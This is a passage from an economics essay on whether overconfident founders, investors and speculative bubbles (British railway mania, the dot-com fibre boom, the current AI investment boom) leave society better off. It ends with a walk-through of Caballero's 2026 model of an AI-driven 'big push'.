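| 100 | 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 107 (the best number) | 94% |

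A larger group does best with more independent people, but they should make up a smaller share of the group because each one's information helps more followers. The best share is 31% in a group of 100 and 11% in a group of 1,000. Beyond that share, another independent person adds little to what the majority already reveals and gives up the chance to benefit from it.

The benefit also depends on other people recognizing overconfidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first person in line has slightly better information than the rest, the second person defers to her and so does everyone after him, so the whole crowd relies on a single hint. If people mistake confidence for knowledge, they will also defer to an overconfident person whose hint is no better than their own. The crowd will then be right 60% of the time, which is worse than the 63% it would have reached if nobody had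 seemed better informed.

### Martyrs and lucky fools

Dosi and Lovallo argue that the knowledge that makes established firms good at what they do also limits where they look for new ideas. Searching elsewhere usually fails, so a founder who judged the odds accurately would often not try. Dosi and Lovallo suggest that overconfidence keeps the search going, and that even failed attempts add to what the industry knows.

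In a simulation that Dosi published with two colleagues, firms learn about a new technology by using it, and some of what they learn reaches other firms. The first users pay for this learning, and later users get part of it free. Under some assumptions, a technology that is plainly better than the old one spreads only if overoptimistic founders adopt it first. Those founders fail, but what they learn makes the technology worth adopting for everyone else.

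The history of medical imaging machines fits this account fairly well. Of 15 newcomers that entered a new branch of the business early, only two still existed in 1990, compared with 10 of 15 early entrants already established in the industry. Dosi and Lovallo judge that the newcomers' innovations did more for the industry than for the newcomers themselves. The start-up Docutel dominated the early American market for cash machines, but by late 1986 it and every other start-up had left. The companies that did best came from related businesses such as safes and computers. In semiconductors, by contrast, some start-ups became the leaders.

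These cases show that pioneers often lose to the companies that follow them. They are weaker evidence that pioneers misjudged their odds, since a few pioneers might have earned very large returns. They also do not show that the established companies would have stayed out of the market if nobody had gone first.

Nye (1991) takes the idea furthest in *Lucky fools and cautious businessmen*, arguing that the few big winners don't earn enough to cover everyone else's losses, so the average founder would do better not to start a business. Society still gains, because most of the value of a new industry goes to workers, customers and later firms. The New York Times' *A Vital Economy Suffers Fools Gladly* (2001) contrasts Nye's view of the winners as lucky fools with that of the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who saw entrepreneurs as shrewd people taking risks that paid off overall.

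Nye uses this to explain why Victorian Britain fell behind the United States and Germany. Historians had found that British businessmen invested sensibly, and Nye suggests that this was the problem. The explanation is ingenious but hard to test, because the three countries differed in many other ways, and slow growth alone doesn't show that Britain had too few overoptimistic entrepreneurs.

Economists would normally recommend subsidizing an activity that benefits outsiders. Nye replies that a government cannot tell which new businesses deserve a subsidy, whereas overoptimists finance the whole range of possibilities themselves. But some subsidies, such as a tax credit for any company that does research, do not require the government to choose. Overoptimism is therefore not the only way to fund activities that benefit outsiders.

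### How large are the spillovers?

William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in American business kept only about 2% of the social value of their innovations during the second half of the twentieth century. That share counts profits above the normal return on capital. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices.

*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), by Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, compares the cost of research with the income it adds. Suppose a country spends 2.7% of a year's income on research, and this raises its income by 1.8% permanently. At a discount rate of 5%, that gain is worth 1.8 / 5, or 36% of a year's income, which is about 13 times what the research cost. This calculation is generous because it credits research with all growth in income per person. But even under very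 conservative assumptions, Jones and Summers found it hard to get an average benefit below $4 for each dollar spent.

One advantage of their method is that it already accounts for waste, since the cost includes every failed and duplicated project and the benefit includes only growth that took place.

Both estimates are averages, but overoptimistic investors also fund projects that a careful investor would have turned down, and many of those are presumably worse than average. If research yields $4 per dollar on average, an additional project has to be at least a quarter as productive as the average one to be worth its cost. At $13 per dollar, it only has to be a thirteenth as productive. Society could therefore still benefit if overoptimism funds a lot of mediocre research, though not an unlimited amount.

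Much AI investment goes into data centres rather than research. A company that builds one can charge customers for every hour they use it, so it probably keeps a larger share of the value than an inventor whose idea anyone can copy. Applying Nordhaus's 2% to the hyperscalers' capital expenditure would greatly exaggerate the spillovers.

Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe looked for a direct link between overconfidence and innovation among chief executives of large listed companies between 1980 and 1994. They judged the executives' confidence by how they handled their stock options. A chief executive's finances already depend heavily on the company, so he has good reason to cash in valuable options early and put the money elsewhere. If he holds on to them, he probably expects the share price to keep rising. According to the abstract, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Overconfident Innovation*, companies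 led by such people had more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The association was stronger in competitive industries.

Citations are a useful measure because they show other inventors building on the work, a kind of spillover. The direction of causation is less clear. A board with promising research may deliberately hire a bold chief executive, and a chief executive who holds his options may simply know that the research is going well. Galasso and Simcoe found the pattern within companies over time as well as between companies, which rules out some of these alternatives but not all.

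Overconfidence in chief executives has drawbacks too. *Overconfidence and Timing of Entry* (Pires and Santos-Pinto, 2020) cites a study by David Hirshleifer and colleagues in which overconfident executives invested more in innovation and obtained more patents, but their companies' returns varied more. It also cites Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate, who found that overconfident executives tend to destroy value through unprofitable mergers.

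### Entry that takes customers from rivals

A new business can make money for its founder without creating much value. Suppose it costs 40 and earns 50, of which 45 is profit taken from competitors and 5 is new value. The founder gains 10, but society spends 40 to get 5. Economists call this business stealing. Overoptimism brings in more such businesses, including some that don't even earn back their costs.

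Customers may gain if an overconfident newcomer drives down prices. Pires and Santos-Pinto model two competing firms, one of which sometimes believes that its costs are low when they are high. This mistake makes it more likely to enter first and produce more than it should, which lowers the price. Customers gain, while the two firms together lose. Slight overconfidence benefits society overall if high costs are not much higher than low ones, but if the difference is large, society loses because too much output comes from an inefficient firm.

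Competition to make the same discovery is wasteful in a similar way. Suppose each lab in a patent race spends 30 and has a 60% chance of success, independently of the others. The patent is worth 100 to the winner, and each lab that joins is equally likely to win it.

| Number of labs | Chance that at least one succeeds | Increase from the last lab | Expected prize per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60 points | 60 |
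| 2 | 84% | 24 points | 42 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 9.6 points | 31.2 |
| 4 | 97.4% | 3.8 points | 24.4 |

Founders who judge their odds correctly will start up to three labs, because the third founder still expects to earn slightly more than the 30 a lab costs. A fourth lab enters only if its founder is too optimistic. If the discovery is also worth 100 to society, even the second lab is a waste, since it adds an expected value of only 24, and the fourth adds less than 4.

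If the discovery is worth 1,000 to society, the fourth lab adds about 38 and is worth having. Accurate judgement would then have left too few labs, and the founder's mistake corrects that. Large spillovers can therefore justify a good deal of duplicated effort.

This depends on the labs trying different things. If all four use the same method, and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone, only the first lab adds anything, however valuable the discovery is. The leading AI labs train similar models by broadly similar methods, so an additional lab probably adds less than the table implies. The table also leaves out any danger the race itself creates.

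### Optimists who make borrowing expensive

Overoptimists can also keep better projects from getting money. David de Meza and Clive Southey argued in 1996 that new small businesses are mostly started by people who are too optimistic. Pires and Santos-Pinto note that this would explain why so many small firms fail, why they rely on bank loans instead of selling shares, and why banks refuse some of them credit.

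Suppose realistic borrowers repay 90% of the time and optimists 60%, and a bank lends to equal numbers of each because it cannot tell them apart. If it lent only to realists, it could break even by asking for 111 back on each loan of 100. With both groups, the average chance of repayment is 75%, so the bank has to ask for 133. A realist whose project would bring in 130 if it succeeded can no longer afford the loan, even though her project is worth funding, with an expected value of 117 and a cost of 100.

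When overoptimistic entrepreneurs cause other projects to lose funding, the damage can exceed the optimists' own losses, and it falls partly on people who made no mistake. Spillovers from the optimists' projects may not make up for this damage, because the projects that lost funding might have had spillovers too.

### Would better judgement be preferable?

Hogarth and Karelaia reject the idea that overconfidence is good for society. In their view, people would do better to learn more about their own abilities, because that reduces both failures and missed opportunities. Their simulations for a market in which the top 31% can succeed support this:

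| How people judge their own skill | Share who enter | Entrants who fail | People staying out who would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without bias, but imprecisely | 11% | 35% | 26% |
| Too highly, and equally imprecisely | 38% | 50% | 19% |
| Without bias, and much more precisely | 17% | 7% | 18% |

Raising everyone's confidence by 0.9 standard deviations reduces missed opportunities about as much as better judgement does, but half of the entrants then fail, far more than with better judgement.

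This is a good reply to anyone who wants to encourage founders to be bolder, but it doesn't answer Nye. In Hogarth and Karelaia's model, a missed opportunity is a business that would have been profitable for its founder. Nye is concerned with businesses that are unprofitable for their founders but benefit everyone else, and perfectly informed founders would turn all of those down. Judgement is also hard to improve in a new field. Hogarth and Karelaia recommend detailed study of an industry and practice with accurate feedback, and neither is possible until somebody has tried to build a business in that field.

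### From founders to investors

Professional investors are overconfident too, at least about their ability to pick ventures. Hogarth and Karelaia cite a study of 51 venture capitalists in Silicon Valley, 96% of whom overestimated how well they could predict which new ventures would succeed. The more overconfident investors made less accurate decisions. Hogarth and Karelaia also cite a study in which venture capitalists preferred founders with a strong "desire for success", although ventures with such founders did worse. If investors generally choose this way, they give the most money to founders who are already too optimistic.

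But a fund can spread its money over many companies, which a founder cannot do with a career. Åstebro and colleagues report that founders' shares were worth nothing in almost three-quarters of about 22,000 venture-funded American start-ups, while the average value was $5.8 million. A founder who disliked risk would have been wise to take a salaried job. A fund that owned part of every company could have backed the same start-ups without misjudging their odds. Society may therefore get many of its risky experiments from overoptimistic founders and clear-headed investors. Investors need to be overoptimistic only to fund projects that lose money as a group.

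Breaking cascades helps most when investors have only a few choices, such as whether to join a funding round, because cascades are most likely then. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that when people can vary their actions by small amounts, each action usually reveals some private information and the group keeps learning. Buyers of listed shares can choose how many to buy and what to pay, so they should need fewer overconfident people among them to keep learning. Professionals still copy each other, though. In an experiment that Bikhchandani and colleagues cite, financial professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices instead of their own information.

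Bernardo and Welch's argument also supports only investors who depart from the crowd. An investor who funded a frontier lab when few others would may have given the market new information, but one who buys AI shares in late 2026 because everyone else is buying them adds very little, however optimistic he is. Overconfident investors would now reveal the most by funding unpopular approaches or betting against popular ones. Any defence of a market-wide bubble has to rest instead on what the money builds.

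Investors finance business stealing and duplicated research, so both objections apply to them in full. But an investor can own shares in several competitors. Microsoft has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if one takes customers from the other, Microsoft bears part of the loss. Such an investor has some reason to avoid paying for the same discovery twice, which a founder with one company does not. However, Microsoft also sells computing power to both labs, so duplicated research increases its sales.

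The objection about borrowing costs changes if lenders are overoptimistic too. If the bank in the example wrongly believed that all its customers would repay 90% of the time, it would ask everyone to repay 111 for every 100 borrowed. The realist would keep her loan, and the bank would get back only 83 on average. The bank's optimism would protect good borrowers from paying for bad ones, but it would also fund more bad projects and leave the bank with the loss. This version may describe AI lending better than the original, since the hyperscalers have raised very large sums without apparent difficulty.

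Nye's defence of lucky fools relies partly on their risking their own resources. Founders mostly do: in Cooper and colleagues' survey, the typical founder worked at least 60 hours a week in the business, and about half had invested $20,000 or more. Fund managers mostly invest other people's money, and managers at hyperscalers spend their shareholders' money. A saver whose pension fund buys AI shares has not chosen that risk, and may not know that the fund owns them. Her losses must be weighed against the spillovers just as a founder's are, but it is harder to argue that she accepted them.

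## Did past technology bubbles leave society better off?

A market-wide bubble can benefit society if what it funds is still useful after investors have lost their money. The economist Carlota Perez argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that this had happened repeatedly, with railways, electricity and cars among her examples. During the phase she called installation, speculators finance infrastructure that cautious investors would not. After the bubble bursts, other companies put that infrastructure to profitable use in the deployment phase. Ben Thompson, who summarizes her account in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, credits the money-losing investments with making deployment possible.

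### Why speculators might build what others would not

Nobody can test a new network until somebody builds it, and Janeway's productive bubbles fund the building. In the passage DeLong quotes, speculators pay for the network years before anyone finds a profitable use for it, and the companies that eventually profit are mostly new. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, adds that manias may partly make up for the chronic underfunding of innovation.

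Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber's book *Boom* makes a different argument, that a shared belief coordinates investments that depend on each other. In the 1990s, internet providers and search engines made online shops a better business idea. The shops bought advertising, advertising paid for free content, and free content gave people a reason to buy internet access.

Suppose an online shop and a delivery network each cost 60 to build. Each will be worth 100 if the other exists and nothing if it does not. A founder who thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will be built expects only 50, so neither founder builds. If excitement raises both founders' estimates to 70%, both build, which proves their optimism right, and each makes a profit of 40. But if customers turn out not to want online shopping, the same optimism causes each founder to lose 60.

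Hobart and Huber distinguish these bubbles, in which investors bet that the future will be very different, from bubbles like the one in American subprime mortgages, which did far more harm. That distinction is easier to draw in hindsight. Hobart told Thompson that the book was "an exhortation", meant to inspire people to start something, so its examples are not a neutral sample.

Thompson uses virtual reality as an example of what happens without a bubble. Since late 2020, Meta's virtual reality division has taken in $10.8 billion and spent $83.2 billion, and Thompson wonders whether many start-ups would have invented more. They might have, but people may not want the headsets.

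### Britain's railway mania

Parliament had to approve each new railway in Britain. It authorized 91 miles in 1843, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Construction followed, and spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, not far below the national government's entire budget (Odlyzko, 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*). FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* puts the peak at 7% of Britain's GDP and half of all investment in the country. By comparison, the four largest AI spenders together plan to spend the equivalent of a little over 2% of American GDP in 2026.

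Nearly all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, and most of them did badly. The best-known index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. The period is famous for fraud, but Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, puts most of the blame on bad forecasts:

| New lines | What promoters promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
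| Construction cost per mile | About £20,000 | £30,000–40,000 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £2,000 | £1,000–1,500 |
| Revenue as a share of cost | 10% | 2.5–5% |

The East Anglian Railway was one of the worst. Its promoters forecast an annual profit of 7.7% of the construction cost. In 1855, several years after it opened, its revenue was only 3.7% of that cost, before paying for staff, coal or repairs.

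Railway companies kept building after shareholders had lost hope, because a line had to be finished to earn even a little. By 1851 Britain had 6,890 miles of railway in service, three times as many as in 1844, and many of those lines still carry trains. People used them from the start. Odlyzko's figures for mileage and revenue per mile imply that passengers and freight customers paid about £15.3 million in 1851, up from £7.3 million in 1844.

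Whether society benefited overall depends on how much those customers gained beyond what they paid. A typical new mile cost £35,000 and brought in £1,250 a year. If running costs took the share of revenue that the East Anglian's promoters expected, about £790 was left. A 5% return would have required £1,750, so investors fell short by £960 a year. To offset that shortfall, customers had to value the service at nearly 1.8 times what they paid. That seems plausible for people who had previously travelled by coach, but not for those who switched from an older railway.

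An earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, turned out well even for investors. Share prices collapsed, but the lines were profitable a few years later (Odlyzko 2010, *This time is different*). Investors in the 1840s remembered this and ignored warnings.

### Fibre and the dot-coms

Odlyzko estimates that telecom companies spent roughly $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States in the late 1990s. European mobile companies spent about as much on licences to use radio frequencies for a new generation of phones. Shareholders regretted both investments, but the licence fees went to governments, so taxpayers gained what shareholders lost. Building the fibre networks, however, used up some of society's labour and materials.

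Shares lost far more value than that. The Nasdaq index fell 77% between March 2000 and September 2002, and Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, put the loss at $4.4 trillion. After inflation, the index did not recover until 2018. But most of that $4.4 trillion had never paid for anything. If a share rises from $10 to $100 and falls back, someone who bought at the top has lost $90 to the seller.

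The real waste was in companies like the online toy shop eToys. In February 2000 investors valued it at $7.7 billion, although its revenue the year before was $30 million. It closed 13 months later. Goldfarb and Kirsch estimate that 50,000 people hoping to become millionaires founded internet companies between 1998 and 2002. Most of them could have done other work instead.

The fibre was largely idle at first, but it later became the backbone of the modern internet. Thompson argues that internet use became almost free because the companies that laid the fibre went bankrupt. Suppose a cable cost $100 million and its owner needs $10 million a year to repay lenders. If the owner fails and somebody buys the cable for $20 million, the new owner needs only $2 million a year and can stay in business at much lower prices.

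Prices fall mainly because there is too much fibre and owners would rather sell capacity cheaply than leave it unused, though bankruptcy also contributes. Lower prices move money from investors to users, which by itself makes society no richer. Society gains when low prices let people do things they would not otherwise have done, such as watching films online.

The boom also produced inventions that anyone could use. In 1999 Microsoft, trying to beat its rival Netscape, gave its browser a way to update part of a page without reloading all of it. This later allowed people to do office work in a browser, which weakened Microsoft's dominance in software. Google, founded in 1998, learned to run a huge website on cheap standard computers when many internet companies were buying expensive specialized ones. These cases support Hobart and Huber better than the railways do, because each depended on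 many other people going online at the same time.

The benefits are surprisingly hard to find in economic statistics. Wray (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the economist Robert Gordon's finding that the internet barely shows up in American productivity figures. Wray blames weak spending across the economy, not the technology. Productivity figures also miss much of the value of free services, so they probably understate what the fibre made possible.

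### What hot markets fund

Individual cases cannot show whether bubbles generally fund better ideas or just more bad ones. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) studied 12,285 American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004. They measured how hot the market was by counting the other start-ups that received their first funding in the same quarter, and followed each company until the end of 2010.

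Moving from a quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to a busy one (the 75th) raised a start-up's chance of bankruptcy from 20% to 35%. But among start-ups that reached the stock market, the same move raised a company's value by $54 million, when the average value was about $300 million. Start-ups from busy quarters also obtained more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

This pattern could arise because exciting but risky technologies attract money. To find out whether money itself changes what investors choose, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the sums that buyout funds had raised one to two years earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, but pension funds and universities tend to invest in buyout and venture funds at the same time. Some of the money reaching venture funds therefore has nothing to do with new inventions. When the researchers looked only at this money,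 the pattern became stronger. That is good evidence that plentiful money makes investors bolder, unless a rise in buyout fundraising is also a sign that investors will be more willing to take risks two years later.

The larger successes may not pay for the extra failures. In another sample that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite, 13% of venture-funded companies went public. A 13% chance of being worth $300 million is worth $39 million. If the company would be worth $54 million more, that chance is worth $46 million, but the gain disappears if the chance of going public also falls to 11%. Companies funded in quiet markets were more likely to go public. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect that only the most experienced investors made money on their bolder choices. Society may have done better than the investors, given the extra patent citations.

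### Patents in a bubble

Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, used more than a million patents to compare what investors thought inventions were worth with what the inventions later earned. They counted an industry as being in a bubble if its shares had at least doubled in two years, beaten the market by 100 percentage points, and gained more than 50% over five years. This gave them 74 cases between 1962 and 2017, counting each year of a bubble separately. Some of these may have been justified booms, in which case the study would understate the effect of bubbles.

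Researchers measured the value of a patent by how much the company's share price moved in the three days after the patent was granted. In a bubble, investors valued each patent about 30% more highly than usual, and a company's combined patents for the year 40% to 50% more highly. Profits over the next five years were no higher than usual.

Inventors also obtained about 15% more patents in each field during bubbles. These patents could have benefited society without benefiting the companies that owned them. Across all years, a company's sales were about 1.7% higher when companies working on similar technology had done 10% more research, and only about 0.2% lower when its direct competitors had done 10% more. On average, companies therefore seem to gain more from research on similar technology than they lose from their competitors' research, though the extra patents in a bubble may be less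 useful than most.

Investors normally mark down a company's shares when its competitors innovate. In a bubble they largely stop doing so, even though the innovation hurts the company's sales as much as ever. Haddad and colleagues attribute this to disagreement about which company will win. Each company's shareholders think it is the best, so they do not worry about its rivals. Anyone judging an invention by share prices in a bubble would therefore overestimate what it will earn and miss the harm it does to competitors.

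### Bubbles that left little behind

People remember railways and the internet because they changed the world, which makes them a biased sample of past bubbles. *How Speculation Affects the Market and Outcome-Based Values of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) describes a boom most people have forgotten. After an expedition brought back 34 tons of sunken treasure in the 1680s, English investors poured money into treasure-hunting companies, and inventors registered 17 patents for recovering treasure between 1691 and 1693. Later expeditions found only a few cannons. Some historians credit the boom with helping to create England's stock market, but it left little useful technology.

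Ireland's housing bubble of the 2000s left half-built estates that nobody wanted. Quinn and Turner point out in *The Bubble Triangle* that it also wasted education, because people had trained as architects and builders for jobs that disappeared. They accept that some technology bubbles are useful, and they find that bubbles do the most damage when they bring down banks.

Goldfarb and Kirsch tried to avoid the bias by starting from technologies instead of bubbles. They examined 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, and asked which had set off a boom and bust that also drew in inexperienced investors with a persuasive story. Bubbles were more likely under four conditions:

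- Nobody knew which companies would profit or how.
- Investors could buy shares in companies that depended almost entirely on the technology.
- A simple story about the future was circulating.
- Many inexperienced investors were able to buy.

They then checked these conditions against 30 newer technologies. AI seems to meet at least the first three.

Bubbles are common when an important technology arrives, but some technologies, such as lasers and polyester, spread without one. Sorescu and colleagues (2018), in *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, tested 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found bubbles in about 73% of them, according to Wealth Professional's *Study of 175 years of data reveals insights*.

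Goldfarb and Kirsch also compare the arrival of electric lighting in two cities, where there was a bubble in London but not in Cleveland. The inventor Charles Brush demonstrated electric street lighting in Cleveland in 1879, and a small group of wealthy businessmen there financed his company and mostly kept their shares. In London, small investors could trade easily and had two weeks to pay for their shares. British electrical companies attracted about £7 million in the first five months of 1882, and then their shares crashed.

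After the crash, gas companies helped persuade Parliament to pass a law that slowed the spread of electric light. London's streets stayed dark well into the 1890s, while New York and Paris had lighting. In this case the bubble seems to have delayed the technology it financed, though the gas companies might have secured the law without a crash.

People also forget booms that never ended in a crash. The economist William Goetzmann studied 42 national stock markets from 1900 to 2014. After prices at least doubled within three years, they fell back to where they started only about 10% of the time, according to PBS's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn't always come down*. A national market is more diversified than a single technology, so the risk of such a fall is probably higher for AI shares.

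### Would somebody have built it later?

Building even a useful network may waste money if society could have waited for it. Suppose a network costs $100 million and nobody needs it for five years. At an interest rate of 5%, building it in five years would cost the equivalent of $78 million today. If construction also became 20% cheaper in the meantime, it would cost $63 million. Building early therefore wastes $22 million to $37 million, unless having the network ready leads people to find uses for it sooner.

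The history of railways offers some support for waiting. Governments in most other countries helped pay for railways, so a country could get a network without relying entirely on private speculators. Odlyzko notes that some critics at the time thought Britain could have designed its network more efficiently. Companies competing for the same traffic had little reason to plan the network as a whole.

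But waiting would not necessarily have meant more careful investment. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, finds that another mania in the 1860s added about as much track as the one in the 1840s, and that opaque accounts helped hide what investors were paying for. Britain might well have built the missing lines later, but perhaps with other speculators' money.

Delay would probably have done more harm with the internet, because programmers needed many people online before they could learn what to build. The economist Ricardo Caballero has modelled how high share prices can help an economy make such a leap. But neither history nor theory shows that the bubble had to be so large, and half as much fibre-optic cable might have supported the same inventions.

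### What an AI crash would leave

Perez's account works best for assets that last long enough to be useful after a crash. Thompson accepts that AI chips are a problem for this account, since most hyperscalers write them off over about five years and even that may be too long. The table shows how much of an asset's useful life would remain if it stood idle for five years after a crash. The figure for railways and fibre is a cautious assumption.

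| Asset | Useful life | Share left after five idle years |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | 5–6 years | 0–17% |
| Data-centre buildings and power supply | 15–20 years | 67–75% |
| Railway or fibre network | At least 30 years | At least 83% |

If 65% of spending goes on equipment that lasts six years, as at Alphabet, and the rest goes on assets that last 15 to 20 years, $100 of spending would be worth only about $35 after five idle years. The same amount spent on a railway would still be worth at least $83.

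This comparison is too harsh if customers use the chips before a crash. Computing is in short supply, so much of the benefit is arriving during the boom. Investors are already subsidizing people who use AI at prices below its full cost. The comparison also leaves out knowledge. Thompson observes that AI companies cannot keep their innovations secret for long, and better training methods will still work on the next generation of chips.

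Thompson's main reply is that the boom also pays for chip factories and electricity. Companies such as TSMC and Samsung are building factories in the United States, which depends heavily on Taiwan for advanced chips. Power has limited Microsoft and Amazon more than chips have, and American electricity generation had grown very little for two decades. If speculators built too many solar or nuclear plants and went bankrupt, the next owners could sell cheap power for years, much as the buyers of bankrupt telecom companies sold cheap capacity.

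Wray takes the opposite view. The dot-com bubble left infrastructure that proved useful, but Wray expects the AI bubble to leave "waste and destruction" and compares its fragile financing to the run-up to the 2008 crisis. The prediction of waste is convincing for many of the chips, if a crash leaves them idle, but less so for buildings and power lines that other industries could use.

Thompson may be too optimistic about electricity, however. Wray cites an estimate that data centres will need 57 gigawatts of power between 2025 and 2028, about 4% of American generating capacity. Even if all of it came from new power plants and later became available to everyone else, it would be a modest addition. China added about 1,500 gigawatts in four years, more than the entire capacity of the United States, so a country can expand its electricity supply without an AI bubble.

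## Can an overvalued market build an AI economy that accurate prices would not?

Without its railway mania, Britain might have built the same lines later. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes an economy that never builds much AI if investors price it accurately, but becomes permanently richer if they overprice it for long enough, even though prices later fall.

Caballero has revised this mathematical model several times. The June 2026 version sets out the argument, and the July revision keeps its main results and adds a fuller numerical example. The figures below come from that example or follow from it.

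### Why the cost of funding falls

Adding equipment to a fixed workforce normally brings diminishing returns. An insurer with ten clerks gains little from a twentieth computer. But AI capital, such as a data centre running trained models, does the same work as the clerks. If the insurer buys both computers and AI capital, the AI adds labour that uses the computers, so the return on capital stays level while AI spreads. Returns diminish again once companies run short of data, power or ways to use AI.

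The income from AI goes to the people who own it. In the model, workers own nothing and spend all their wages, while capital owners save. Caballero follows the economist Ludwig Straub in assuming that owners value wealth for its own sake, so that the richer they are, the lower the return they will accept:

*R* = *ρ* / (1 + *θW*)

Here *R* is the interest rate at which owners are content to hold their wealth, *W*. *ρ* is the rate they would require if they cared only about consumption, and *θ* is the strength of their desire for wealth itself. In the example, *ρ* is 7% and *θ* is 1. When wealth rises from 1.30 to 1.74, the interest rate falls from 3.0% to 2.6%.

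### Two places where the economy can rest

Capital has to earn enough to cover wear and pay interest on its market price. The table compares what it earns with this requirement, per dollar of replacement cost.

| Amount of capital (low state = 100) | Yearly earnings | Earnings required |
|---|---|---|
| 100: low state, no AI | 9.11 cents | 9.11 cents |
| 104: companies start using AI | 8.90 | 9.04 |
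| 111: threshold | 8.90 | 8.90 |
| 125: AI reaches its limit | 8.90 | 8.68 |
| 133: high state | 8.56 | 8.56 |

Between the low state and the threshold, capital earns too little to be worth replacing, so companies let it wear out and the economy falls back to the low state. Between the threshold and the high state, capital earns more than enough to justify replacing it, so companies add more until the economy reaches the high state. The economy can stay in either state but not at the threshold, because a small push in either direction would send it toward one of them.

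All of this depends on owners' desire for wealth. If *θ* were zero, the interest rate would be the same however rich they became, and the economy would have only one steady state.

### Why accurate prices leave it at the low state

Companies invest more when the market puts a high price on capital:

growth rate of *K* = *ψ* ln *q* − *δ*

*K* is the amount of capital, and *q* (Tobin's q) is the market price of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it. *ψ* measures how strongly investment responds to that price, *δ* is the share of capital that wears out each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. With *ψ* at 0.4 and *δ* at 5%, capital stays constant when *q* is 1.13. If *q* rises to 1.18, capital grows by 1.6% a year.

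The economy therefore needs a price above 1.13 to leave the low state. An investor who judges returns accurately has no reason to pay that price, because new capital would at first earn less than its required return, and interest rates would fall only after someone had paid for the transition.

Caballero argues that when the economy starts in the low state, the prospect of profits in the high state cannot justify investors paying more now. Any higher starting price would eventually leave owners with nothing to consume, or would depend on earnings that never come. The argument relies on assumptions about the possible paths of prices and capital, which Caballero checked for the numerical example but did not prove in general.

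### How a mistake can carry it across

Now suppose that investors overestimate the return on capital:

*Rᵖ* = *Rᵃ* + *x*

*Rᵖ* is the return owners perceive, *Rᵃ* is the actual return, and *x* is the extra return they wrongly expect. This belief raises *q*, which raises investment. The belief produces nothing by itself, so owners have to consume less to fund the construction.

At the low state, investors price capital as if the high state were coming only if *x* exceeds 0.29 percentage points. Once companies start using AI, each addition to capital makes owners richer and reduces the optimism required, until none is needed at the threshold.

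The belief also has to last. Actual returns keep disappointing investors, who gradually learn from them:

*x* after *t* years = *x*₀ / (1 + *h*₀*t*)

*x*₀ is the initial belief, and *h*₀ is how quickly investors learn. In the example, capital needs at least four years to reach the threshold, even if owners consume almost nothing. If optimism were only slightly above the minimum, capital would grow far more slowly, and the optimism would fade before capital reached the threshold.

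Caballero compares two booms that both start with investors expecting 5 percentage points too much.

In the successful boom, investors learn slowly, and their error takes 20 years to halve. Share prices jump, companies build quickly, and interest rates rise because so much investment needs funding. Capital passes the threshold while investors are still too optimistic. Prices then fall gradually as the error fades, but they stay high enough for capital to keep growing until it reaches the high state. There, *q* returns to its starting value of 1.13, while capital remains high.

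In the failed boom, investors learn fast: their error halves in the first year and falls to 1 point after four years. Investment slows, and before capital reaches the threshold, the remaining optimism becomes too weak to support the boom. Prices then drop suddenly. Companies no longer fully replace data centres and other capital as they wear out, so the economy shrinks back to the low state.

AI share prices fall on both paths, so a fall would not show which path the real economy was on. That depends on how much capital companies have installed by the time prices fall.

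### A belief that never comes true

"Big push" models describe economies that stay poor because nobody invests unless others do. In these models, expecting others to invest can be enough to make everyone invest, as with the online shop and the delivery network described earlier. The investors in Caballero's model, by contrast, are wrong even when the boom succeeds, because they never receive the extra return they expected.

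This is also the main difference from a model that Caballero published in 2006 with Emmanuel Farhi and Mohamad Hammour. In that model, investors with accurate expectations could take the economy from the low state to the high one. The early versions of the AI paper worked in the same way:

| Version | Does the boom require investors to be wrong? | Interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | No | Fall throughout the boom, slowly at first |
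| February and May 2026 | No | Stay high early on, then fall sharply |
| June and July 2026 | Yes | Rise during the boom, but end lower than they began |

In Caballero's December version, investors became confident together, their confidence raised investment, and the resulting growth justified the prices. A loss of confidence could just as easily cause a crash. *You gotta’ believe!* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the abstract of an early version. Caballero's February version kept the self-fulfilling boom but changed the path of interest rates. In May, Caballero still wrote that high valuations were "not a symptom of irrational exuberance".

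Only the June version supports the claim that society needs investors to make mistakes. In the early versions, an economy could reach the high state without anyone overestimating returns. But Caballero changed several things at once in the June version, including how owners decide what to consume and how strongly investment responds to prices. The need for a mistake may therefore depend on technical choices that the paper does not test against data.

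### Who gains and who pays

In the high state, the economy has a third more capital than in the low state and produces 11% more. Wages are 3.5% higher because each worker, human or AI, has more conventional equipment to work with. But human workers' share of total income falls from 66.7% to 62.3%, since the income from AI labour goes to the AI's owners.

Workers receive about 22% of the extra output. About 64% goes to replacing the larger stock of capital as it wears out, which leaves 14% for owners to consume. Total consumption therefore rises by about 5%, less than half as much as output.

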